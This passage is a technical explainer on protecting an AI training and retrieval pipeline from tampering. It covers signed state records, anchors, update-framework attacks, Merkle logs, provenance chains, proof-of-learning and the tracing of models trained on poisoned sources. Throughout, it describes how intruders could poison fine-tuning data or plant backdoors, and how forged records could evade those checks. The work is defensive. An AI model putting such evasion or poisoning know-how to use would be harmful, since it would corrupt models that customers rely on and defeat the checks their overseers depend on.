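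The share of entries that have ever changed underestimates the number of reviews needed. Within 30 days, 3.32% of the servers changed their descriptions, and one review for each would total about 630 in a registry of that size. The daily mismatches add up to 1,161, because some descriptions change repeatedly and new servers keep arriving. The hashes cover only the descriptions, so a tool could start behaving differently without causing a mismatch.

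When a source publishes no hashes, the company can hash and sign its own copy, but this only detects later changes. A third party with an older copy may have better evidence of what the source originally published. For example, Carlini and colleagues published their own hashes for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it.

Another fallback is to compare copies from different places. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of containing a false warranty, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are false is then about 0.03%, so agreement between two copies is good evidence. But if all three come from the same server, one intruder can alter them all, and the chance remains 1%.

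Users can also compare copies to detect a maintainer who gives them different lists, either deliberately or because someone has broken into the maintainer's systems. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public transparency log of addresses, captions and hashes, so that all users can confirm they received the same list.

The company could compare the warranty in help desk article 4821 with the one printed in the kettle's manual. A difference would reveal a mistyped or falsified article. If the manufacturer wrote both from the same wrong figure, they would match, and the company would need a third record, such as its own purchase contract, to find the error.

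## How can a pipeline detect that its state has been changed?

The company's state file changes every night, so an alarm on every change would be useless. Before using the file, the pipeline must check that its own last run wrote it and that no later version exists. The first check would catch an intruder who moves the cursor from 5 to 8 October, and the second would catch one who restores last month's file.

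### From a plain hash to a signature

The simplest protection is to store a hash of the state file in a second file beside it. At the start of each run, the pipeline recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. This detects disk damage, a file that a crash left half written, and a manual edit to the cursor by an engineer who forgot to update the hash. It doesn't detect changes by an intruder who can write to the folder, because the intruder can replace both files.

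With a MAC or a digital signature, the intruder would also need the key. A MAC is enough if only the pipeline checks the file, but a signature is better if the training job or an auditor checks it too.

The pipeline must also refuse unsigned files, or an intruder could avoid the check by removing the signature. OpenTofu, an open-source tool for managing cloud infrastructure, applies a similar rule to encryption. According to OpenTofu's *State and Plan Encryption*, once a user turns encryption on, the tool refuses to read plain-text state because someone could have manipulated it. To let OpenTofu read an older, unencrypted file, the user has to add a temporary "fallback" setting and remove it after the first encrypted save.

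OpenTofu also warns that its encryption does not protect against a replay attack, in which someone supplies an older state file. Signatures do not protect against this either, so the file from the night of 5 September would still verify a month later.

If pipelines share a key, an intruder can also replace one pipeline's state with another's. Suppose the company has an hourly pipeline for customer orders that signs its state with the same key. At noon on 6 October, the intruder could copy that pipeline's state over the support pipeline's. The signature would verify, but the cursor would be close to noon, so that night's run would miss the morning's edits. The signed content therefore has to include the names of the pipeline and its source.

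### Sequence numbers and an anchor

Terraform, the infrastructure tool, deals with both problems using two fields: "serial", a number that rises as the state changes, and "lineage", an identifier for one state's history. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, the command will not upload a state file if the destination has a higher serial or a different lineage. A "-force" option turns off both checks. Because the command performs the checks, they don't stop someone from writing to the storage directly.

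IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft standard for updating the built-in software of devices, requires an increasing sequence number to prevent attackers from reverting a device to an older version. The number can be a timestamp. For a nightly pipeline, a counter that rises by exactly one with each record is more useful, because a jump from 412 to 414 shows that a record is missing.

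The pipeline can check a sequence number only by comparing it with one it has saved. If it saves that number in the same folder, an intruder can restore both files from the same old backup, and the numbers will match. The company therefore needs a copy of the latest number and hash, here called the anchor, somewhere the intruder can't write. The anchor could be a single database row under a separate account. The pipeline has to update the row every night, but the database can restrict it to raising the number by one, so that someone who steals the pipeline's login can't lower it.

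Cloud providers face the same problem when they hold a customer's data. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, presents an anchor as a service for programs that run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The service keeps an append-only ledger that a program can use to check whether an item from storage is the latest version. A small program in its own protected area maintains the ledger, and several copies of that program run in case one fails.

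Each state record should also contain the hash of the one before. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's cloud account, does this. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, it writes a digest file every hour with the names and hashes of the log files it has delivered, plus the hash and signature of the previous digest. If someone deletes a digest from the middle of the chain, the next one refers to a missing file. But deleting the newest digests breaks no links, so only an anchor would reveal the loss.

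CloudTrail writes a digest even for an hour without activity. The company should likewise write a record every night, even if there were no edits, so that a missing record always signals a problem. CloudTrail also starts a new chain, with empty "previous" fields, whenever a customer turns validation off and on again. An intruder could use a similar restart to discard the company's history, so the pipeline should accept the first record of a chain only with a named person's approval.

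The chain has to be checked in a separate step after it is written. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* says that turning on the integrity feature delivers the digests but doesn't validate anything. The customer has to run the check, which AWS says covers only log files referenced in a digest.

### The record to sign

After the run on 5 October, the company's state record might look like this, with shortened hashes:

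```json
{
  "pipeline": "support_articles",
  "source": "help-desk/articles",
  "sequence": 412,
  "previous_hash": "7c1e09fa...",
  "cursor_field": "updated_at",
  "last_value": "2026-10-05T21:14:09Z",
  "hashes_at_last_value": ["a41f09c2"],
  "manifest_hash": "b3d85e20...",
  "articles_received": 41,
  "repeats_discarded": 1,
  "articles_loaded": 40,
  "written_at": "2026-10-05T22:03:40Z"
}
```

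The manifest hash ties the cursor to the data. Without it, an intruder could replace the manifest with last week's and leave the state record alone. The pipeline received 41 articles because the inclusive lower bound returned the last article from the previous night again. A later investigator can check that removing this article leaves 40, and compare that count with the help desk's own figures.

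The same JSON record can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and either change would alter the hash. The pipeline should therefore sign the exact bytes it stores, or convert every record to one fixed layout before signing it.

### Reading and writing the record

At the start of each run, the pipeline goes through these checks:

```text
read the record and its signature
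    signature does not fit                        -> stop
    pipeline or source is not this job's          -> stop
read the anchor (sequence number and hash)
    same number and same hash                     -> continue
    record is one ahead of the anchor, and its
    previous_hash equals the anchor's hash        -> move the anchor up, continue
    anything else                                 -> stop
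cursor is later than the current time             -> stop
current manifest does not match manifest_hash     -> stop
```

At the end it saves its work in this order:

```text
1. write the new data to new files, leaving the old files in place
2. list all current files and their hashes in a new manifest
3. build the new record: next sequence number, hash of the old record,
   new cursor, hash of the new manifest, counts and time
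4. sign the record
5. in one transaction, make the new manifest current and replace the record
6. move the anchor to the new number and hash
```

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If the pipeline crashes before step 5, the old record, manifest and anchor still match, and the next run repeats the work. If it crashes between steps 5 and 6, the record is one ahead of the anchor, and the next run moves the anchor up. If the pipeline moved the anchor first, a crash would leave the record one behind, which would look the same as someone restoring an old file.

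Some tools already protect against crashes. dlt commits its state together with the data, according to dltHub's *Advanced state management for incremental loading*. It also keeps that state in a table at the destination, as dltHub documents, so an intruder who can write to every table there can change both the cursor and the data. The small open-source loader faucet instead saves a new bookmark only after the destination confirms the data.

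The company loads data into both a training file and a retrieval index, and one transaction may not be able to cover both. The pipeline can instead write a new version of each and list both versions in one manifest. Making that manifest current switches both at once, as long as the training job and the chatbot check it for the right version before they read.

### Lessons from software updates

A computer that downloads a software update also must verify that the files are genuine and current. The Update Framework, an open specification for secure updates, uses four main kinds of signed file. A root file lists the keys for the other three. Targets files list the hash and size of each downloadable file, and a snapshot file lists the version number of every targets file. A timestamp file, which an automated process frequently re-signs, gives the version and hash of the current snapshot file.

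The Update Framework's *Security* describes the attacks this arrangement is meant to stop. To prevent rollback, clients save the number of the last version they accepted and reject any lower version. The company's training job could do the same by saving the sequence number of the record it last trained on.

In a freeze attack, someone keeps offering the client the same files so that it never receives new ones. If an intruder disabled the company's nightly run and its alerts, the training job would still find record 412 at the end of October. The record's signature would verify and its number would match the anchor. An expiry date inside the signed record would expose this. If the record expired at midnight at the end of 6 October, the next nightly run would have two hours to replace it, and after that the training job would reject it. Clients of the framework compare the expiry date with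 the time when the update began, so a file that expires during the update is still accepted. A training run that lasts three days likewise needs to compare the expiry date with its own start time.

A mix-and-match attack combines files that never existed together, such as tonight's training file and last month's index. The snapshot file prevents this by fixing the versions of all targets files at once, and the company's single manifest does the same. The framework also requires every targets file in one snapshot to appear in the next, so an attacker can't drop one without being detected.

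In a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises a version number so far that genuine later updates look old. Similarly, moving the cursor to 8 October makes the edits of 6 October look already loaded. To recover, the framework's operators replace the keys for the timestamp and snapshot files. Clients then delete their saved copies of those files and accept lower numbers again.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls frequent signing by far the most controversial part of the framework and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. This objection matters less for a pipeline that already writes a new record every night. However, expiry dates add a way for the pipeline to fail without an attack. If the nightly run breaks on a Friday, the training job will not start on Saturday.

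A rollback check can also be present in the code but have no effect. In go-tuf, the framework's Go implementation, a bug made the check use a default version number of zero, so it always passed. The program also saved some files as trusted before it finished checking them, according to the vulnerability report at Ecosyste.ms. Version 0.3.0 fixed the problem. The company can test for such bugs by restoring an old signed record in a copy of the pipeline and confirming that the run stops.

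### How a log proves that its history is unchanged

The anchor works only if the company trusts whoever runs it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach designed a log for use when nobody trusts its operator. After each entry, the operator signs and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the entire log. Auditors collect these roots and ask for inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one.

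Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has six today. Write h12 for the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and so on:

```text
yesterday's root = H(h12, h34)
today's root     = H(yesterday's root, h56)
proof            = h56
```

The auditor, which already has both roots, combines yesterday's root with h56 and compares the result with today's root. If the operator changed entry 2 overnight, the hash of the left half of today's tree would no longer equal yesterday's root, and the operator couldn't find a value of h56 that made the result match today's root. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes inclusion and consistency proofs of the same kind for public logs.

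An operator could still show different logs to different people. Each log would be internally consistent, so auditors have to exchange the roots they receive or read them from one public place. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator can alter entries without detection if it knows nobody will ever check the root that covers them. The company could email each night's sequence number and hash to its security team and its outside auditor, but at least one of them would have to compare the emails with the chain.

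In a plain hash chain, an auditor has to process every entry between two points. Proving that a log of 80 million events contains one randomly chosen event might take an 800-megabyte trace, compared with about 3 kilobytes for Crosby and Wallach's tree. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. According to their slides, it also answered more than 8,000 audit requests a second.

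The company doesn't need that efficiency for its state. It will add one record a night, or about 3,650 in ten years, and an auditor can read them all. The signed ledger of data changes that government agencies recommend would grow faster, by about 200 entries a night. At the prototype's slower speed, adding a night's entries would take about a tenth of a second.

The tree also reduces the conflict between append-only records and deletion. Suppose the company flags every ledger entry that it must keep. A branch of the tree is flagged if anything below it is, and the hashes cover the flags. The operator can then delete an unflagged branch, leaving only its hash and flag status, and an auditor can verify from what remains that the operator deleted no flagged entries. For example, the company could remove the text of a withdrawn descaling instruction and still prove that the rest of the ledger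 is intact.

### Checks that need no keys

A cursor records the time of an edit, so it can't be later than the present. At 22:00 on 6 October, this check rejects a cursor of 8 October but accepts one of 10:06 on 6 October. Using the end of the previous run as the limit would catch both. That run ended at 22:03 on 5 October and can't have loaded an article edited after that. The company can take the end time from the orchestrator and allow a few minutes for differences between clocks.

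The next check compares row counts with the source, using a query that doesn't depend on the cursor. At the end of the run on 6 October, a separate program could count the help desk articles with an "updated_at" time in the 24 hours before 22:00. If there are 40 and the pipeline loaded none, someone needs to investigate. The same comparison reveals the smaller change to the cursor, where the help desk has 40 articles and the pipeline loaded 36. Running the query a day later might give a lower count, because articles edited again in the meantime would have newer timestamps.

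Counts can match even when the content differs, so the company also needs a periodic full comparison. Once a week, a program could read all 10,000 articles, hash each one and compare the hashes with those the pipeline recorded when it loaded them. This would also find deleted articles and those that the supplier restored with old timestamps. It would require about 43,000 reads in thirty days, compared with 300,000 for a full load every night, and an outdated article would remain for a week at most. NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK similarly advise curators of web datasets to periodically download the listed data again and remove or flag anything that has changed.

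These comparisons should run under a separate account that can read the help desk and the index but can't write to either, so that someone who steals the pipeline's login can't also falsify the results. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to move a cursor, so the company should give them a command that writes a new signed record with their name and reason. Otherwise they will edit the file directly, and staff will learn to ignore the alarms that follow.

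The company can also put each night's record in write-once storage, which blocks overwriting and deletion for a set period. An intruder could still add a false record or point the job at another folder, but investigators would still have the genuine records. This protection depends on the storage product working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach observe about commercial "write only" appliances. For CloudTrail's digests, AWS suggests the milder measure of requiring a second login factor to delete a file.

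### The moved cursor and a stolen key

With these checks in place, an intruder who changes the 5 to an 8 in the state record gets no further than the start of the next run, because the signature no longer fits. Other attempts get further:

| What the intruder does before the run on 6 October | First check that fails |
|---|---|
| Changes the cursor to 8 October | Signature |
| Restores the signed record of 5 September | Anchor, which has number 412 where the record has 382 |
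| Copies in the order pipeline's signed state | Pipeline name |
| Signs a cursor of 8 October with the pipeline's own key | Cursor later than the current time |
| Signs a cursor of 10:06 on 6 October with the pipeline's own key | End of the previous run, or the row count |

None of the cryptography detects the last two attempts. An intruder with the key can write record 413, include the correct hash of record 412 and sign it. They don't need to change the anchor, because the forged record is one ahead of it. The pipeline will treat the record as the result of an interrupted run and move the anchor up itself. The company can make this harder by having the pipeline move the anchor in such cases only if the orchestrator's history shows a run that crashed after record 412.

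The forgery also leaves an extra record in the chain. The run on 6 October has to build on the forged record 413, so it writes record 414, and the chain gains two records for one scheduled run. A program that compares the number of records with the number of runs would detect the extra one, as long as it allows for changes that engineers made through the approved command.

An intruder who can change the pipeline's code doesn't need to do any of this. The altered program could skip article 4821, report that it loaded 40 articles when it loaded 39, and sign an otherwise normal record. The full comparison would still find the old version in the index, because it runs under another account and doesn't use the pipeline's counts.

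The intruder still can't change records from before the break-in without leaving evidence, though later records may be false. Crosby and Wallach call this property forward integrity. The anchor and the security team's emails contain the hash of record 412, so nobody can replace that record unnoticed, even with the key.

### Storing and replacing keys

The Update Framework advises operators to keep all keys offline except those for the timestamp file and the list of download sites. It also rules out automated keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on for the files they install. A pipeline that signs its own output at 22:00 every night can't follow this rule. The company can limit the risk by keeping a root key offline and using it only to approve the pipeline's key for a few months at a time. It can also have a person sign each version of the fine-tuning set before training, with a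 key the pipeline never uses.

The pipeline's private key should not be in the state folder or the code. A key-management service can sign each record the pipeline sends it and return the signature, so the key never leaves the service. Someone who steals the pipeline's login can still request signatures, but the company can stop this by blocking the login and can check the service's log to see what it signed.

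When the company replaces a key, old and new records need a trusted link between them. For root keys, the framework provides this link by requiring both the old and the new keys to sign the new root file. A client that has been offline for a year downloads each intermediate root file in turn and checks it against the one before. The framework can also require several people's signatures, so that one stolen root key is not enough to approve a new root file.

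When an encryption key changes, OpenTofu tries the new key first, then the old one if that fails, and always saves with the new key. The company could use the same method for signatures, but it should stop accepting new records under the old key once the pipeline has saved one under the new key. Otherwise someone who stole the old key could keep signing new records with it. The company has to keep the old public keys to check old records. CloudTrail identifies the right public key by including its fingerprint in each digest, and AWS lets customers look up the keys for any period.

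Losing a key affects encryption and signatures differently. OpenTofu can't read an encrypted state file without its key, so it tells users to back up their keys first. If the company loses its signing key, it can still verify every earlier record with the public key and use the offline root key to approve a replacement.

### After a failed check

The run should stop before it requests any articles. Training jobs that use the same manifest should stop too. The chatbot can keep answering from the last index version that passed, unless the company suspects that version as well.

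A failed check may have an innocent cause. AWS warns that CloudTrail may redeliver missing digests out of order after a fault, so the chain can look broken for a while. An engineer at the company may have edited the file directly, or someone may have replaced a key without telling the team. These causes are worth checking first, but the pipeline should stay stopped in the meantime.

Before anyone repairs anything, the company should copy the state record, its signature, the anchor, the recent manifests, the access logs and the orchestrator's history to storage that the pipeline's account can't reach. A repair overwrites some of this evidence, and routine clean-up may soon delete more. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends recording who changed training data, what they changed and when, all of which an investigator will need.

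Suppose the intruder signed the 10:06 cursor, and the company had not yet set up the stricter time limit or the row counts. On the morning of 12 October, the weekly comparison finds four outdated articles. The latest record is 419, counting the forged one. All the signatures are valid, so the company can't use them to find where the trouble began. Three of the four articles might have changed again since, but the missed edits all date from the morning of 6 October, and record 413 has no matching run, so the last record the company can trust is 412.

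Staff can't restore record 412 itself, because the pipeline would reject it as a rollback. After replacing the stolen key, they should write a new record, number 420, containing the cursor from record 412, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. This keeps both the forgery and the repair in the chain.

The next run, on the night of 12 October, requests every article edited since 21:14:09 on 5 October, up to 280 in total. It replaces the old passages in the index with the current ones. The pipeline should rebuild the training file from the version in record 412's manifest, or the articles it loaded after that date would appear twice. This is possible only if the company has kept the older files. AWS recommends keeping versions of both training data and models so that an organisation can return to a good one quickly. A full comparison should follow, because a reload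 by timestamp misses deletions and articles with old dates.

If the company can't find a record it trusts, it can discard the state and load all 10,000 articles again. A help desk of this size can do that in one nightly run, but the Airbyte user whose transfer would take about 100 hours would have old data or none for more than four days.

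## Can provenance be carried through to the trained model?

The company can now check that its training file contains what the pipeline loaded. But its customers use the trained model, whose weights are numbers with no record of the files used to produce them. To connect the model to the training file, each program in the process has to record what it read and wrote.

### A chain of signed steps

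The in-toto framework uses two kinds of signed file for this. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may carry out each one and which earlier output it must read. Each program then signs a link for its own step, containing the hashes of its input and output files. For the company's fine-tuned model, the links might contain:

```text
step     read                         wrote
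export   help-desk articles           raw.jsonl        a3f0...
clean    raw.jsonl        a3f0...     clean.jsonl      5c1d...
pair     clean.jsonl      5c1d...     training.jsonl   e87b...
train    training.jsonl   e87b...     support model    2f6c...
         base model       91aa...
```

To verify the chain, the company checks every signature, then confirms that each step read exactly the file that the step before it wrote. Suppose an intruder replaces clean.jsonl with a copy in which article 4821 promises a five-year warranty. The pairing program hashes the file it receives, and the links no longer agree:

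```text
clean    wrote clean.jsonl    5c1d...
pair     read  clean.jsonl    0b77...    no match: reject the training file and the model
```

Restoring the original file doesn't help the intruder, because the pairing program has already signed the hash 0b77. All four signatures are still valid, though, so a checker that verified only signatures would accept the model.

The layout guards against a skipped step. If someone fed raw.jsonl straight into the pairing program, every hash would match, but the layout requires that program to read the output of the cleaning step. Neither the hashes nor the layout covers anything before the export, such as a false warranty already in the help desk.

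SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a related framework for software builds. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes its provenance as a record of the finished file, the system that built it, the build's definition and parameters, and its dependencies. SLSA's build levels grade how hard it is to falsify that record. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's own steps from accessing the signing key.

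If the company ran its pairing script on a level 3 service, an engineer who edited the script couldn't make it sign a false record, but could still make it add a false warranty to the training file. The record would correctly identify the edited script, and someone would have to notice that this was not the approved version. As Koch points out, a signed build record is evidence of how a file was produced, not that the file meets its requirements.

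### Why training is harder to check than cleaning

The company can check the output of the cleaning and pairing programs by running the same code on the same input on a second computer and comparing the output hashes. This works if the programs keep records in a fixed order, leave the current time out of their output and use a fixed seed for any random choices.

Training rarely repeats so exactly. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total:

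```text
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the result is rounded. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that these differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. If the company retrained its support model and got a hash other than 2f6c, it couldn't tell whether the cause was tampering or rounding.

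They conclude that in-toto and SLSA only shift this problem, because the verifier must trust whoever signs the record instead of checking the file. An attacker who controls the training cluster could add 90 poisoned pairs, about as many as the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor needed, and have the cluster sign a link that lists only training.jsonl. The signature would be valid, and nobody could disprove the link by retraining.

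In a similar attack on software early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to publish a release that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised pipeline can give malicious code valid signatures, because the legitimate build system produced the code. They also found that the 48 open-source projects in their sample of a typical AI system's software depended, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages, any of which might affect what a build or training job signs.

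Their most practical proposal is to rerun every step that can be repeated exactly and use the stronger methods only for training. In the company's chain, the verifier would then have to trust only the training job's record. The company has to keep that record from the start, since it can't recreate a lost one by training again.

Another suggestion is to measure how much honest runs vary and check whether a rerun falls within that range. This could expose a model that behaves very differently from the rest. It would be less effective against backdoors, which ordinary tests can miss.

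### Hardware that signs for the software

A trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor that Nimble relies on, lets a remote user verify which program was loaded into it. The processor hashes the program's code as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies. The user can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved training program. If an intruder changed the program, its hash would be different, even if the intruder had full control of the operating system.

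Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, protected only part of a training run. They put the component that selects training examples in a protected area on an Intel or Arm processor, which signed the component's hash and the training settings at the start. This added 3–6% to the running time. The model's intermediate calculations stayed outside the protected area by default, so the figure doesn't cover protecting a whole training run.

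The method also depends on the chip. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (*ZKPROV*, 2025) object that protected areas require everyone to trust a central party and are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware attestation promising but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. Even a perfect chip would only confirm which program ran, so the program also has to include the hash of training.jsonl in what the chip signs. Otherwise, an intruder could give the approved program a different file.

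### Rerunning parts of the training

Although a whole training run doesn't repeat exactly, a short stretch nearly does if it starts from the same weights and uses the same examples. Proof-of-learning relies on this. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and records the examples used between them. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and checks whether each ends close to the next checkpoint.

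Researchers later found ways to forge such logs for less than the cost of honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, report. Their own system keeps the idea of rerunning intervals but limits what a trainer can change afterwards. Before training, the trainer publishes a blueprint that fixes the dataset, model design and procedure. After each epoch, or full pass through the data, the trainer puts the checkpoints in a Merkle tree and publishes its root. The verifier then picks segments at random, using a random value that didn't exist before the root was published. For each segment, the verifier calculates:

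```text
error = distance from rerun's end to claimed end / distance from start to rerun's end
```

The error is close to 0 for a segment that was trained honestly. It is 1 if the trainer skipped the segment and submitted the same weights as its start and end. The verifier sets the error limit between these two values by rerunning segments of a model it has trained itself.

If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier draws k of them, the forgery passes only when every draw misses, which has a probability of at most (1 − s)^k. Nguyen and colleagues drew ten segments of 50 steps each and tested three kinds of small neural network:

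| Share of the run fabricated | Upper limit on forgeries that pass | Forgeries that passed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% exceeds the limit mostly by chance, because in nearly all of those runs none of the ten segments drawn was fabricated. The verifier would need to draw 29 segments to catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated.

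SciCheck also examines statistics of the gradients, the calculated changes that guide each training step. One attack reverses the sign of a random share s of these numbers. This shrinks their average to (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s of its original size but leaves their squares unchanged. The check divides the squared average by the average square, so the result falls to (1 − 2s)² of its original value. Reversing 30% of the signs leaves 16%, well below the 40% limit, but reversing 10% leaves 64% and usually passes. Statistics copied from a genuine run also look normal under this check, and in the tests most of the detection came from the rerun segments.

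Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mainly because the verifier first trains a reference model. Rerunning the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission. But the networks had at most about 500,000 parameters, compared with 13 billion in the largest gibberish-backdoor experiment. The researchers also did not test forgeries designed to survive a rerun or build the public ledger.

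SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had altered the labels, because the verifier reran the segments on the dataset in the blueprint. It would miss poison already in that dataset, such as the false warranty, because both sides would train on the same data and their weights would match. In these runs, spot checks would also have had only a 1.5–12% chance of detecting a trainer who tampered with a single segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor.

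### Proofs that keep the data private

The verifier needs the training data to rerun a segment, but a hospital or supplier may be unable to share it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation meets stated conditions without revealing its private inputs.

In ZKPROV, the data owner signs a description of the dataset that includes the root of a hash tree over its records. The model provider fine-tunes a base model on the data and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The provider then uses secret values tied to the signed description to derive a list of unpredictable numbers, multiplies each weight change by one of these numbers, and adds up the results for each layer. The proof shows that the signature is valid, that the subtraction and sums are correct, and that the proof belongs to one question and answer.

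None of these conditions covers the training itself. With three weights, the sums might look like this:

```text
numbers tied to the signed dataset:             5    4    1
changes from training on that dataset:          3   -1    2     15 - 4 + 2 = 13
changes from training on different data:        1    6    0      5 + 24 + 0 = 29
```

Because both sums are correct, a provider that held the signed dataset could apparently train on something else and still produce a valid proof. Namazi and colleagues claim that a model could not have reached its state without exposure to the stated data. But their formal test of soundness counts a proof as forged only if it uses a description that the owner never signed, so the test doesn't cover this case.

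The ZKPROV paper describes a test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model fine-tuned for the test on 800 biomedical questions. It reports that a laptop took 1.45 seconds to create a proof covering 32 layers and 1.06 seconds to check it. The paper gives identical times for a test with three datasets and eight layers, and its comparison with other systems lists proof creation at 122 seconds. These figures need an independent test before anyone relies on them.

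Verifiable Fine-Tuning attempts the harder task of proving each training step. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the training rules and the root of a Merkle tree that covers the examples and each one's source, licence and preprocessing. A proof for each step then shows that its examples came from that tree, that the weight update followed the rules, and that the step started from the weights the previous step produced. The system combines these proofs into one for the whole run.

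This is practical only because the method trains small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for that layer has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The proof also approximates some functions and uses rounded numbers, so it allows small deviations from the exact calculation.

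Akgül and colleagues needed 16.8 seconds to prove a training step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, using a server with several GPUs and texts of up to 2,048 tokens. If the company made one pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 64, proving all 157 steps would take about 44 minutes at rank 8. Checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds. The method reduced the model's quality, raising perplexity by 2–3%. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed, as it should.

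They acknowledge that proving changes to all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation. Their results, like those for SciCheck and ZKPROV, come from the developers' own tests.

The system can prove that a run respected quotas, such as at most 5% of examples from one category. The company might use this to limit pairs written by manufacturers. However, 5% of 10,000 pairs is 500, more than enough for a backdoor like the one in GPT-3.5-turbo. A customer who saw only the proof couldn't read the examples to look for the backdoor.

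For now, signed links, reruns of the cleaning and pairing steps, and a training service with its own signing key serve the company better than proofs of training. Such proofs would matter more if a supplier fine-tuned the model on data the company was not allowed to see.

### Finding every model that a poisoned source reached

Signed links are also useful when every check has passed and the data turns out to be bad. Suppose the kettle manufacturer announces in November that an intruder altered version 12 of its question-and-answer collection before the manufacturer signed it. The company had added all 600 records to the 10,000 pairs from its own articles. It can search the links for the collection's hashes, then for the hash of everything made from it, and so on:

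| Item | Made from | Affected? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set 30 | Support articles | No | Keep |
| Sales model | Base model, training set 30 | No | Keep |
| Training set 31 | Support articles, version 12 | Yes | Rebuild without version 12 |
| Support model | Base model, training set 31 | Yes | Fine-tune again from the base model |
| Compressed support model | Support model | Yes | Compress the new support model |
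| Small phone model | Answers written by the support model | Yes | Generate new answers and train again |
| Combined model | Support model, sales model | Yes | Combine again |

The company can't repair the last three models until it has a new support model. The phone model was never trained on the manufacturer's collection, but it learned from a model that was. The search has to use hashes because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, people often give a compressed copy the same name as the original.

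They argue that in-toto and SLSA can represent only steps with one input and a repeatable result. The claim about inputs seems too strong, since the training link above lists both a dataset and a base model. Their argument about decisions is more convincing. If the company had used some of the manufacturer's questions to choose between two candidate models, the altered collection could have affected the choice without changing either model's weights. A record of files read during training would not show this, so the company should also record which tests each release had to pass.

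The table shows which models the altered records could have influenced, but not whether they did. The company could compare version 12 with a corrected copy and find that the intruder changed only one descaling answer. It could also continue training the existing model on clean data, but earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how well that removes a backdoor. Fine-tuning again from the unaffected base model is safer, and the company would need to retrain on only about 10,000 pairs.

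Restarting from a checkpoint partway through the run would save little training. With 10,600 shuffled records in batches of 64, an average batch contains 3.6 of the manufacturer's records, so the model probably learned from some of them in its first step. If only one record was false, it would appear halfway through the first epoch on average, and restarting from a checkpoint before that point could save about half of that epoch. To choose the checkpoint, the company would need a log of which records each batch contained, the kind that proof-of-learning requires.

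If the poison was in the base model's training data, the company couldn't repair the damage by fine-tuning again from that model. The base model's provider would have to retrain it, possibly from scratch, and every model in the table would depend on the result.

In its report on the abuse images in LAION-5B, the Stanford Internet Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the search for those models because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. They also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that provenance information on Hugging Face was widely incomplete and rarely signed.

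Better record formats alone would not fix this, because model providers may have reasons to keep their sources private. A licence may forbid disclosure, the training method may be a trade secret, and naming the sources may expose the provider to legal claims. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose signed statements that reveal only selected facts, backed by contracts or regulation. The company could ask its base model's provider for a narrower commitment, to search its records whenever a source turns out to be poisoned and report whether the model used it.

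## How can a retrieval index be kept true to its sources?

The company can check the retrieval index by comparing every passage in it with the article it came from. This is easier than checking a trained model, because nobody can read out what a model learned from article 4821. To compare the passages reliably, the company needs to know how the index stores an article and how the nightly job decides what to change.

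### From an article to an index record

The index stores each of article 4821's three passages with some metadata and its embedding, or vector, which an embedding model computes from the text:

```json
{
  "id": "4821-2",
  "text": "The kettle has a two-year warranty...",
  "vector": [0.031, -0.118, 0.067, ...],
  "source": "help-desk/4821",
  "access": "public"
}
```

When a customer asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the index returns the passages whose vectors are closest. A passage's vector therefore determines whether the search finds it. Its text is what the chatbot reads, and its metadata controls who may see it. An error can occur in any one of these even when the other two are correct.

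### How the update job decides

With three passages for each of 10,000 articles, the index holds 30,000 vectors. To avoid recomputing them all every night, the job keeps a record of what it has already indexed. LlamaIndex, an open-source library that connects language models to documents, keeps a "document store" with a hash for each document's identifier. By default, it treats each incoming document like this:

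```text
identifier not in the store          -> embed the document and add it
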